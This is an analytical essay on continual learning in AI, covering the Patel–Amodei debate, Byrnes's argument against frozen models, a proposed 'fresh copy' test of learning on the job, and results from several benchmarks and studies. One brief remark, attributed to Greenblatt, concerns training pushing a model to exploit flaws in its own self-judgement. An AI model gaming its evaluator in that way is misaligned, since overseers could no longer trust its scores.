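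The tools are mostly familiar to number theorists. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the hardest part to long chains of theta lifts, to Galois representations and to bounds of a type from Iwasawa theory, all of which predate the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But Torres also mentions two other mathematicians who discussed what the proof's new ideas could lead to.

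Nobody can settle this yet, because nobody understands the whole proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is a 265-page draft that still depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) compares the proof to a book that Alpöge took off a shelf, which everyone can now try to read. Mathematicians may recognise a new concept only once they have rewritten the proof in a form they can follow.

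If the proof contains only old concepts, Byrnes's prediction will stand, but it will matter less than it seemed to, because models will have solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics without the ability that Byrnes says they lack. If mathematicians do find a new concept, that will count against the prediction, but they will still have to ask where the concept came from. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late on. We can't tell from the finished proof how much the model learned from its context during those months, or whether its weights stayed the same throughout.

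The size of the proof is also strong evidence that a model can build on a large body of unfamiliar material. Its main theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results, according to Rubinstein. Many come from existing libraries, but a large number must have been new, so they couldn't have been in any model's pretraining data. People and models together used them consistently enough for the proof to pass a computer check.

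However, Lean makes this kind of building much easier because it rejects every invalid step. A model can try again until something works, then rely on the result without remembering why it is true. Byrnes had made a similar point about an earlier system that used Lean, noting that people did mathematics long before such software existed. Patel's writing assistant has no equivalent check for whether a paragraph is dull.

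## Whether to judge learning by its mechanism or by its results

Premise 3 of the difference-in-kind argument is that continual learning requires the system itself to change with experience after training. If "the system" includes everything that affects the next piece of work, such as saved transcripts and notes, premise 3 is hard to deny. But then premise 4 is false, because a service that keeps notes changes with experience even though its weights are frozen. If "the system" means only the weights, premise 4 is true, but premise 3 becomes the claim that learning has to happen in the weights, which needs its own argument. Both premises look obvious only if "the system" changes meaning between them.

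The main reply to the argument builds on this by distinguishing a capability, getting better at a job with experience, from one mechanism for it, changing the weights. Showing that a system lacks the mechanism doesn't show that it lacks the capability unless we also rule out the other ways of getting it. Byrnes tries to do this for deep new concepts, by arguing that activations and notes can't produce them. For ordinary jobs, the most direct way to find out whether a system has the capability is to measure its work.

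### Six months as a video editor

Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast contains most of a suitable test. Patel imagines hiring an AI video editor. After six months, it should understand his preferences, the channel and what works for the audience as deeply as a human editor would, and be able to act on that understanding. He gave even odds that AI would learn this well, in any white-collar job, by 2032. In the February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel restated the test as a choice, asking when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI if each had worked for him for six months. Amodei's hunch was one to three years.

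An employer cares about that choice, but an AI could be chosen without having learned anything on the job. To measure learning, we need to compare the AI in month six with a fresh copy of itself. The copy has the same tools and the show's older episodes, but nothing from the six months of work. For a person, the comparison is with an equally talented new hire. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

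| Editor | Month 1 | Month 6 | Fresh copy in month 6 | Gain from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| AI that starts out excellent | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| AI that keeps useful notes | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| AI whose maker releases a better model in month 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If Q(t) is the quality of the work in month t and Q₀(t) is the quality of a fresh copy's work on the same episodes, the gain is

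G(t) = Q(t) − Q₀(t)

Patel would be as happy with the excellent AI as with the person, although the AI learned nothing from working for him. He would turn down the note-keeper, the only AI in the table that did learn from it. The upgraded AI improved as much as the note-keeper, but a copy that had never worked for Patel would do equally well.

For continual learning, G has to keep growing at a useful speed as long as the job leaves room for improvement. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Parth Asawa defines continual learning as sample-efficient online learning that stays stable over long horizons, and adds that a system must revise its beliefs when new evidence arrives. So the test should include a few episodes recorded after Patel has changed his mind about something, such as how long a clip should be. An editor that kept cutting clips to the old length would lose marks, however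 well it remembered the earlier instructions.

None of these measurements involves looking inside the system. An editor with changing weights and an editor with a well-kept archive get the same score if their work is equally good.

### What a codebase already contains

When Patel described the video editor's job, Amodei answered that a capable AI could learn it by reading. With control of a computer, it could go through the earlier interviews, the edit history and the reactions on Twitter, and ask Patel and the staff questions. Patel replied that mastering the computer would not be enough. His complaint was about the last column of the table. He said models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but he had no ongoing way to help them improve as he could with an employee. Amodei then turned to programming, saying that the model's lack of a year's experience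 at the company isn't high on the list of complaints he sees about Anthropic's coding tool.

Patel suggested that programming is a special case because the codebase (all of a project's source code) acts as an "external scaffold of memory". He didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei thought the example supported his own side. If reading the codebase can teach a model everything a new programmer would have to learn on the job, the context window has supplied all of that knowledge. A person might expect to need six months to understand the code, he said, but "the model just did it in the context".

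Amodei and Patel can both be right. Amodei's example counts against the claim that this kind of learning requires changing the weights, because the model became familiar with the code while its weights stayed the same. Patel's point limits how many jobs the example covers, because a model can't read what nobody has recorded.

The difference between programming and editing may shrink, though, because earlier programmers created the codebase as they worked, and some left comments explaining their decisions. A video editor's project files and finished episodes show what the editor did but seldom why. An AI editor could ask Patel for his reason each time he rejected a clip and save the answer beside the clip. After six months, the show would have something like a codebase. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of his taste Patel can explain and how much a model can infer from the rejected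 clips.

Byrnes has a different objection to the coding example. He argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do an eight-hour programming task by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. This is a fair warning against treating success on an unfamiliar project as proof of learning in any deep sense. But that person would still have to read the project before changing it, and would do better work after reading it, so by the measure above they would have gained something. Byrnes would call this information and reserve the word "knowledge" for new ways of understanding things, but the choice of word doesn't change the score.

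The coding example also raises the question of what has learned. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), points out that he can start a piece of software with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. If Codex had become better at the project in a way that stayed inside Codex, he would lose that improvement by switching. He loses little because the useful results of the work are in the code, where any model can read them. The project as a whole improves with experience, and the model is a replaceable part of it.

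Patel also doubted whether people's reports of these tools could be trusted. He cited a study from the previous year in which experienced programmers, working on code they knew, felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. The study doesn't settle their argument, because it concerned older tools and measured productivity rather than learning. But it is a good reason to score the editor's work directly and ignore the employer's impression of it.

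### A different kind of learner or a slower one

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel's essay in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025). He agrees that language models will never learn continually the way people do, but says that they will "of course" learn continually. He made the same distinction about reasoning, which models do in their own way. Human intelligence inspired AI, but Lambert thinks that requiring AI to work the same way now constrains it. He compares the industry to aircraft makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as they can.

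The comparison is a good answer to anyone who rejects a method only because people don't use it, but it doesn't show that the method works. People are confident that aeroplanes fly because they have watched them do it, and they would need to see good results from an AI editor to be as confident in it. Lambert also expects that developers who keep scaling their systems will get something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". The prediction directly contradicts premise 5 and is doubtful given the history of reasoning models, where scale helped but developers also had to invent a new training stage.

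Lambert quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who once asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. The two sounded the same to Chollet. They are the same within one session, but they differ if the service discards the adaptation afterwards. Patel's co-writer, for example, lost what it had picked up about his style at the end of each chat.

Greenblatt treats AI's weaknesses in judging its own work and in sample efficiency as matters of degree. In his reply at the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that AI was improving at both, although a model's judgement of its own work must also hold up when training pushes the model to exploit any flaw in that judgement. He found it plausible that the best route to continual learning would build on in-context learning.

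If he is right, the editor test measures how fast a system learns, and a system can still learn too slowly to be a useful editor. If Patel releases two episodes a week and comments once on each, he makes 52 comments in six months. A system that needed 1,000 comments to learn his taste would take nearly ten years. Greenblatt expects developers to compensate for poor sample efficiency with other advantages, for example by training a model once on a great deal of experience and then running many copies. This should work for skills that all editors share, but it helps less with Patel's own taste, because running more copies for other people doesn't produce more comments from him.

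In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen calls the division between context and weights, which the whole argument relies on, an artificial boundary. Brains have several learning systems too, but each covers a wide range of timescales. Connections between neurons can change for milliseconds or for a lifetime, and memory for events works over periods from less than a minute to much longer. A language model has one system for the present context and another for everything before it, with no system for the timescales in between.

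Lampinen draws two possible lessons from this. One is that notes, retrieval and occasional distillation into the weights may already be sufficient, and the main obstacles to combining them are cost and technical difficulty. The other is that developers may have to remove the boundary and let several kinds of learning work together at every timescale. Calling the boundary artificial therefore doesn't favour either side. Its artificiality is a reason not to define learning as what happens in the weights. But current models do have the boundary, and it may be why they are poor at building each new skill on the last.

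### Notebooks, textbooks and successors

Judging by results requires a decision about which system to judge and over what period. In some cases, different decisions lead to opposite verdicts.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. Transformer uses the example of Leonard in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on himself because he will forget them. Leonard doesn't learn if we judge him alone from one day to the next, but if we judge him together with his tattoos over several months, he can get steadily better at anything written notes can guide. He still has to reread the notes every time, and if one is misleading, he has no memory to check it against.

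Better notes would help him, but writing them is harder than it sounds. *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay, describes an AI worker that keeps short notes permanently in its context and longer documentation on disk. When it finishes a task, it has to work out what information a fresh copy would lack and how each note would affect that copy's behavior. The essay attributes the poor performance of early memory features to how hard this is. It proposes rewarding a model for how well later copies perform with its notes, on both similar and unrelated tasks, minus a penalty for the notes' length. The proposal is an untested sketch, but if it worked, training before release would improve how well the whole system learned after release, contrary to premise 5.

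Byrnes imagines Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who has a database of knowledge from 1,000 textbooks. Grog's task is to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Grog looks up a laser safety rule but doesn't know what a laser, a nanosecond or a beam diameter is, and the explanations use other words Grog doesn't know. Byrnes says that Grog would need years of study before starting on the invention, and that this study would change the "weights" in Grog's brain.

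If Grog and the database are judged as one system, the design doesn't improve in the first week. Over ten years it might, because Grog's brain can change. Judging by results therefore leads to the verdict Byrnes wants for the first week, so the example is no objection to that approach. It shows that a store of correct text can be useless to someone who can't understand it.

One of Byrnes's readers objected that language models are nothing like Grog because they already understand lasers. Byrnes replied that a person who woke up in 2100 with textbooks from fields that don't exist yet would be as helpless as Grog, and that models are just as helpless with ideas absent from their training. The comparison therefore matters most for work that depends on such ideas, and editing a podcast doesn't obviously depend on them. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz thinks memory features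 and small trained additions to a model don't allow radical changes, but could handle the preferences Patel wants a model to learn.

The period matters even more for a model that its developer retrains each night on the day's transcripts. During the working day the weights are frozen and anything the model learns is in its context, so Premise 4 is true of each day. It is false of a six-month period, because the developer changes the weights about 180 times in those months. One commenter on Patel's essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, who had worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, said that the scenario includes a stage like this, with extra fine-tuning every week and eventually every day. *When Memories Get Good* points out that the gap between updates could shrink to an hour, with notes covering the time between, and that the result would then be functionally identical to continual learning.

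Nightly retraining may not improve the model, however. According to the same essay, a day's work, or even a month's, is very little data for fine-tuning. The developer might change the weights every night, and so have a mechanism for continual learning, yet end up with a model that does no better than a fresh copy.

Finally, we can treat a succession of models as one learner. Another of Byrnes's readers suggested imagining a cognitive scientist who knew nothing about language models and studied ChatGPT as a product over several years. The scientist would find that it had tried various behaviours and now did the ones users had rejected less often. But the company's staff brought about much of this change by reading complaints and choosing what to train on. The reader accepted that the staff then count as parts of the learner. By that standard, the car industry also learns continually, even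 though individual cars don't learn.

This verdict is correct about the company over several years, but it is little use to Patel, who wants to know whether an AI can take over a job. The system to judge is the one he would rent, including anything it stores but excluding the work people do to keep it improving. If he spends every Friday rewriting the instructions, some of the learning is his. When a new version arrives in month four and gets the old one's notes, he can compare it with a copy without them. The difference in performance comes from experience on the job, and the rest of the improvement comes from the developer.

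### Performance that nobody has tested yet

A better defense of premise 3 than insisting on a definition is that nobody can run the editor test for twenty years before deciding what to believe, and two systems with very different futures can score the same on a short test.

The bus program from section two came in two versions, one that averages all the trips so far and one that averages only the last five. Their predictions are identical for the first five trips, so no test of that length can distinguish them, but anyone who reads the code can see that they will diverge after the sixth. After a hundred trips, the expected squared error of the five-trip version is twenty times that of the other. The mechanism is therefore evidence of how a program will perform beyond its tests.

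A system that keeps notes can have a similar hidden limit. *When Memories Get Good* imagines a model with a context window of a million tokens that needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the notes fill the other half in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

An employer who stopped testing on day 49 might have seen only steady improvement. The essay treats 10,000 tokens a day as pessimistic, since most notes could point to documents on disk. At 1,000 a day the space would last 500 days, and a newer model might compress the old notes or have a larger window. So the limit is real, but a system that chose its notes well could take a long time to reach it.

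We can soundly infer a ceiling from a mechanism if we can work out where the ceiling is, if the job would reach it in the period we care about, and if no other part of the system offers a way around it. The five-trip program meets all three conditions. Sutton's remark that the weights of today's assistants never change fails the first condition, because no particular ceiling follows from it. Byrnes's depth argument is stronger because it identifies a limit on what a transformer can work out in one forward pass. But the model can also write, and nobody has shown how deeply it can learn by reading its own text.

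Patel was still making an inference of this kind in August 2026. He doubted that AIs could do whole jobs as competently as people if all they could do between sessions was write text files. Returning to the saxophone students, he concluded that at some point the experience has to accumulate "into the brain". This is convincing for an instrument but less certain for the many workplace skills Patel also has in mind. The files an AI keeps can include the work itself as well as advice about it. Two hundred clips marked "used" or "rejected" might teach a model something about Patel's taste that he could never put into words.

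Experience with similar systems is also evidence, even when we can't calculate a limit. Employers have watched many human careers, so when an editor has improved for six months, they can reasonably expect further improvement without knowing any neuroscience. Nobody has yet watched a frozen model with an archive hold a job for ten years, so we have reason to be less certain about its tenth year than about a person's. The same caution applies to models whose weights change, because earlier training can leave a network less able to learn later tasks, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains.

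### Whether AI needs to learn on the job

The reply to premise 3 supports the claim that frozen models can learn continually. Several of the same people also make the separate claim that these models don't need to. The AI in the table that started out excellent satisfied Patel without learning anything. Someone could accept every premise of the difference-in-kind argument but consider it unimportant because models may already know enough when deployed, or reject the argument and still think that frozen models learn too slowly to hold a job.

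Amodei's case combines the claim that models need not learn on the job with the claim that they can. For the first, he told Patel that pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that this alone might make models better at everything. For the second, he said that a model also learns from its context, somewhat more weakly and briefly than a person learns at work, and that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. He thought that this broad knowledge and learning from context together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and he was more confident that they would bring in trillions of dollars. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two.

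Others also question whether continual learning is necessary. Lambert argues that continual learning, as Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress, partly because companies may want AI to assist people more than to replace them. Lampinen notes that it isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still find something new in that field. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that other problems, such as getting confused, held models back on most useful tasks, though he allowed that Patel's podcast tasks might be an exception. He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best human learners in sample efficiency.

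Patel replied to Amodei that employers commonly report that new staff aren't very useful for the first few months and then become extremely valuable. He doubted that AI would change the world very much without this ability to learn on the job. In the 2025 essay he had guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then, because models could do many of the subtasks but could not build up context as employees do.

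Who is right probably depends on the job and where its knowledge comes from. If the knowledge is much the same at every company, like accounting rules, developers can train it in before release. If it is particular to one company but written down, a model can read it on the first day. Neither approach covers what people learn only by doing the work, such as which jokes an audience has recently grown tired of. Amodei's broad training helps least in jobs that require a lot of this last kind of knowledge.

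Patel's and Amodei's forecasts about the video editor don't distinguish between the two claims. If Patel has no preference in 2028 between a human editor and an AI, the AI may have spent six months learning his taste, or it may have been that good when it arrived. He could find out by giving the next episode to a fresh copy of the AI.

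## Experiments comparing context-based and weight-based learning

Researchers have run versions of the fresh-copy test, but over days at most rather than six months. They have also given the same sequence of tasks to systems that change their weights and to systems that change only their instructions or notes. The most direct comparison of this kind, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), covers eight methods.

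### Eight methods on one small model

The study distinguishes two kinds of change, labeled space and time. A change in space takes the model into a new domain, for example from finance to biology. In a change over time, the task stays the same but facts about the world change, as when a city elects a new mayor.

The main tests all started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with its reasoning mode switched off. The model went through several stages in a fixed order. After each stage, a method could alter the weights, the prompt or anything else, within the same computing budget as the other methods in that test. The researchers then tested the result on every stage, including those the model had not yet reached.

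Write R(i, k) for the score on stage k after the model has learned stage i. If there are K stages, forgetting shows up in the average, over all stages before the last, of

R(K, k) − R(k, k)

For example, if a model scores 70% on finance right after the finance stage and 40% at the end, finance contributes −30 points. A second measure shows whether earlier learning prepared the model for later work by comparing its score on a stage it hasn't reached yet with the original model's score.

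The eight methods fall into four families. Prompting methods leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the text the model reads before each question. GEPA tries variations of a prompt and keeps the best, and ACE maintains a playbook of short tips. Supervised methods train the weights on correct answers. SFT does only this, while SDFT also keeps the model close to the predictions of its previous version, to limit forgetting. Reinforcement learning methods train the weights on the model's own attempts. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, as in the calculation in section three, and SDPO uses pairs of better and worse attempts.

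The last family of methods compresses context. Cartridges keeps the original weights frozen but trains a small artificial key-value cache, which the model loads before each question. Cartridges therefore falls on the border between weights and state described in section four. In-place TTT adjusts some weights while it reads an input and then resets them.

In the test of new domains, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. In one of the tests of change over time, it read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days.

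| Method | Weights changed? | Three subjects in a row | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | No | Large gain in finance, almost all lost after biology | Got worse on later years |
| ACE | No | Similar, but slightly steadier | Better on past years, failed on later ones |
| SFT | Yes | At least one subject ended below its starting score | Near chance |
| SDFT | Yes | All three ended at or above their starting scores | About 50% on past years, up to 62% on later ones |
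| GRPO | Yes | At least one subject ended below its starting score | Got worse on past and later years |
| SDPO | Yes | Finance and biology ended above their starting scores | Held up on later years |
| Cartridges | Only the trained cache | Flat or falling | 55–58% on past and later years |
| In-place TTT | Some, then reset | Flat or falling | 47% on average, with no trend |

The subjects test seems to favour changing the weights, but two features of its design put the prompting methods at a disadvantage. First, the scoring program gave zero to any answer in the wrong format, and each subject required a different format. A prompt that GEPA had rewritten for biology could therefore make finance answers score zero even if the model understood finance as well as before. Second, GEPA kept editing a single prompt from stage to stage, whereas a real service could save the finance prompt and load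 it for finance questions. The forgetting in this test is a weakness of how GEPA stores what it learns, and a frozen model could store it differently.

SDFT's 62% on share prices is weak evidence. By then only one later year was left to test on, and it had 50 reports, so the model got about 31 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and because the test included eight methods, it would not be surprising for one of them to score that high by chance.

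In another test of change over time, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed and also tested it on 50 that hadn't, to see whether learning new facts worsened its performance on old ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last period, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that change all the weights, averaging 1.6 points out of 100 above the untrained model.

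Bad data caused much of this pattern. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat or reorder existing content, so they contain no new fact to learn. In an appendix, the researchers removed such edits and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT then did no harm to the unchanged facts, but like most of the other methods, it didn't learn the changed ones. Only SDPO and GRPO improved, scoring about 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. So reinforcement learning seems to update facts best, but by a small margin. None of the eight methods could look up the current article, which is the usual solution.

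The most lifelike test used chains of tasks in web applications, such as creating a label in Gmail, renaming it and then applying it to an email. On three-step chains, a playbook raised the success rate of a frozen 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model completed none of these chains without training and 40% after training on a larger model's successful attempts. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models differed and the smaller one was imitating a better performer instead of learning from its own experience. Both approaches did badly on ten-step chains.

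The study concludes that prompting alone is not enough in most of these settings. That fairly describes Qwen3-8B's results, but a small model is probably bad at judging its own mistakes and writing notes, so the tests may understate what a frozen model can do. They may also understate what weight changes can do, since each stage of full training made only about 16 updates. The researchers warn that the methods could compare differently on larger models or with reasoning switched on.

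### Separating improvement from starting ability

*Continual Learning Bench*, which Parth Asawa and colleagues built, tests much stronger models, though all of them with frozen weights. It measures each system's gain over a fresh copy, as in the previous section. To compare tasks with different scales, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − fresh score) / (maximum score − fresh score)

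If the maximum score is 1, a weak system that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 and a strong one that improves from 0.8 to 0.85 both have a normalised gain of 0.25. Each has closed a quarter of the gap between its starting score and the maximum, but ranking them by total score would put the strong system far above the weak one.

In one task, a system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for some other products, and nothing in the instructions explains this. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. A good learner works out these conventions early and then needs few queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

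All twelve systems did better with experience than without it, on average over the six tasks. This is direct evidence against the simple form of premise 4, because these systems are leading language models doing realistic work. But the best gain was only 25.4%, and no system learned much from a task about medical studies, in which misleading correlations hid the useful pattern.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context had the best result. Its gain fell to 18.2% when it kept notes instead, and GPT-5.4's fell further, from 20.1% to 7.8%. ACE, the playbook method, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. These results fit Patel's complaint that summaries lose what matters. Asawa and colleagues also measured performance on the first problem after each change in the environment, when a system can draw only on older experience. On this measure, though, Sonnet with notes did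 best, while GPT-5.4 with its full history kept almost nothing useful across such changes.

*Continual Learning Bench* can't show whether changing the weights would work better, because none of the systems it tests changes its weights. Its sequences contain 12 to 120 problems, far fewer than a job would. It also has no human scores yet, so we don't know whether 25% is poor or close to what a person would manage. In late November 2026, it still listed the same twelve systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

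*Learning on the Job* (2026) helps to explain why notes often disappoint. The model Mistral Large made four attempts at each of 97 tasks. Without memory, it solved 13 at least once. It solved 32 when it stored instructions for itself after its attempts, and 51 when it read instructions stored by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Mistral Large's weights were the same in all three cases, so it could use much better notes than it could write. Its own instructions were also unreliable. After a success, it succeeded again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. When it stored its experiences in another form, that figure rose to 88%, but it solved only 16 tasks.

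A larger test is harder to interpret. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing any level would finish 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the tasks and pass about 46% of the levels. The totals alone therefore can't show that Opus 5 learned anything, though it may have, since real levels vary in difficulty. When systems received feedback on a failed level and could try again, they passed a median of 5.3 percentage points more levels. Some of that increase must come from having a second try.

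### Interference within one context

Li, Ding and Hu (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* that tasks can interfere with each other in a frozen model's context, as they do in catastrophic forgetting, even though the context keeps every earlier example.

They studied a simplified attention layer like the one in section four. Suppose a prompt contains many examples of doubling a number, followed by equally many of multiplying by six. The layer adds up what it gets from all the examples, so it ends up multiplying by about four and gets both tasks wrong. If w₁ to wₜ are the correct multipliers for the tasks so far, the squared error that remains on the latest one, however many examples there are of each, is

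[(w₁ + … + wₜ)/t − wₜ]²

Here that is (4 − 6)² = 4. Extra examples reduce random error but leave the average at four. The layer still has the doubling examples in its context but gives them the wrong weight. If the tasks are similar, the same averaging helps, because earlier examples then act as extra data for the current task.

Real language models have many layers and can often pick out the relevant examples, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. Li and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. It classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.4% accuracy after one example. Adding an example of sorting news stories by topic after the film review example lowered its accuracy on film reviews to 47.2%, no better than guessing. With 19 examples of each task, accuracy on film reviews still fell from 92.2% to 53.6%.

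This large drop is a poor example of forgetting something learned on the job, because a model that reaches 93% after a single example could already judge film reviews. It probably failed to identify which task it was supposed to do, and some of its wrong answers may have been news topics. A much larger model might not make this mistake.

*In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used random tasks to avoid the problem of prior knowledge. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had memorised nonsense syllables for the same reason. Each task was a table of probabilities for moving between four or eight states, and the model had to predict the next state from the sequence so far. Labels marked which task each part of the prompt belonged to.

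Kang and colleagues gave the frozen models 500 steps of a target task, either all at once or in five blocks with other tasks in between, then measured how well the models predicted it after up to 700 steps of something else. After practice in a single block, performance dropped sharply as soon as the other task began. With spaced practice, the models retained much more, and for some of them a medium gap between blocks worked best. People show the same pattern. Small networks that learned the tasks by changing their weights retained less and gained little from spacing.

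This shows that frozen models can keep several new tasks apart, and that an operator can help them just by rearranging the context. It is weak evidence that learning in context generally works better than learning in weights, because the researchers compared large pretrained models with small networks built for the test. Kang and colleagues compared the models with people only indirectly, by fitting a psychological model of memory to the results and comparing its settings with those from earlier studies of people. The longest sequences were only a few thousand steps, so everything the models had to remember could still be in their context.

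### Learning a language from a book

None of these tests requires a model to learn a whole subject. Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra would, but nobody appears to have carried it out with any subject. The nearest real test uses Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes how the model gets a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences, and has to translate between Kalamang and English.

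Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2023, scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct version. The best model at the time scored 44.7 translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 translating from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The next year, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire book in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

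The book contains many translated sentences as well as grammatical explanations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the two and found that almost all the benefit came from the sentences. It also reported similar results from fine-tuning an ordinary translation model, which learns by changing its weights. The frozen models had mostly learned from examples, as GPT-3 did, and made little use of the explanations that a student would study.

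In the *Cartridges* experiments, a small model translated better with a cache trained on the whole book than with as much of the book as fit in its context. The cache worked about as well as giving the model a hand-picked selection of chapters. Training helped mainly because the book was too long for the model's context, which is less of a problem for models that can read a million tokens.

Nobody seems to have published Kalamang scores for the leading models of 2026. New scores would be harder to trust because the grammar has been public since 2022 and may be in recent models' pretraining data.

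Even a perfect score would not settle the dispute about new concepts, because a language model already knows what verbs, suffixes and translations are, and Kalamang only combines them in a new way. *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark that puts unfamiliar material such as the laws of an invented country into the prompt, has the same limitation. Models can answer some of its questions, but *CL-bench* points out that only the knowledge is new, while the reasoning comes from the model. Both tests show that a frozen model can learn new facts and rules within a familiar kind of subject.

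### Whether stronger models learn more from practice

Nobody has published a test in which a leading model of late 2026 learns the same job once through notes and once through changes to its weights. But there is evidence on whether newer frozen models get more out of experience than older ones. The best of it comes from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play the opening section, and there are 21 objectives to find and complete.

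Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, even though they could take notes throughout. They scored higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started out better. They kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible card decks. A strategy guide written by an experienced player helped them win only two to three and a half more objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. The models therefore had trouble using good notes as well as writing them.

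Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes. The models' weights were frozen during play, so this is an example of better training before release producing better learning afterwards, which premise 5 rules out.

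High scores alone are less informative. GPT-6 Astra outscored the median human player, but it earned perfect scores on more than half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned. The best human player had exploited the same card. Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests how quickly a player works out the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. This suggests that frozen models need not learn slowly, at least in short games with clear feedback.

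Earlier evidence was less consistent. On *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% from experience and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%, though the margins of error overlap. The improvement at Earthborne Rangers may not continue beyond the first few games. For a while Epoch AI also gave models 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but stopped in September because the extra playthroughs made little difference.

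## What it takes to let the weights change after release

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them, so the equation θ(t+1) = θ(t) from section two records a decision by the operator. An operator who decides otherwise gets

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + Δ(t)

where Δ(t) is the change that follows from the model's latest experience. Unfreezing the weights is easy. Finding a good Δ is hard, because most changes to a trained network make it worse. Premise 5 holds that no amount of pretraining supplies continual learning. It would need at least a qualification if pretraining made good changes easier to find, or made bad ones less harmful.

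### Training on what users do

A developer can keep training a model after release, using records of its work. Cursor does this with Composer, the model behind its coding agent, and calls the method real-time RL (reinforcement learning). Cursor described the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS. Its software records how users react to Composer's work, for instance by keeping an edit or sending an annoyed reply. The software converts these reactions into rewards, a training run uses them to adjust the weights, and Cursor then releases the new version. The cycle can take as little as five hours, so users may get four or five versions of the model in a day.

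In its simplest form, reinforcement learning makes the change

Δ = η · A · ∇ log P(response | context, θ)

The last factor is the direction the weights have to move to make the response more likely. A is the score relative to the average from section three, and η sets the size of the step. If users keep short edits and delete sprawling ones, the model will learn to write short edits more often.

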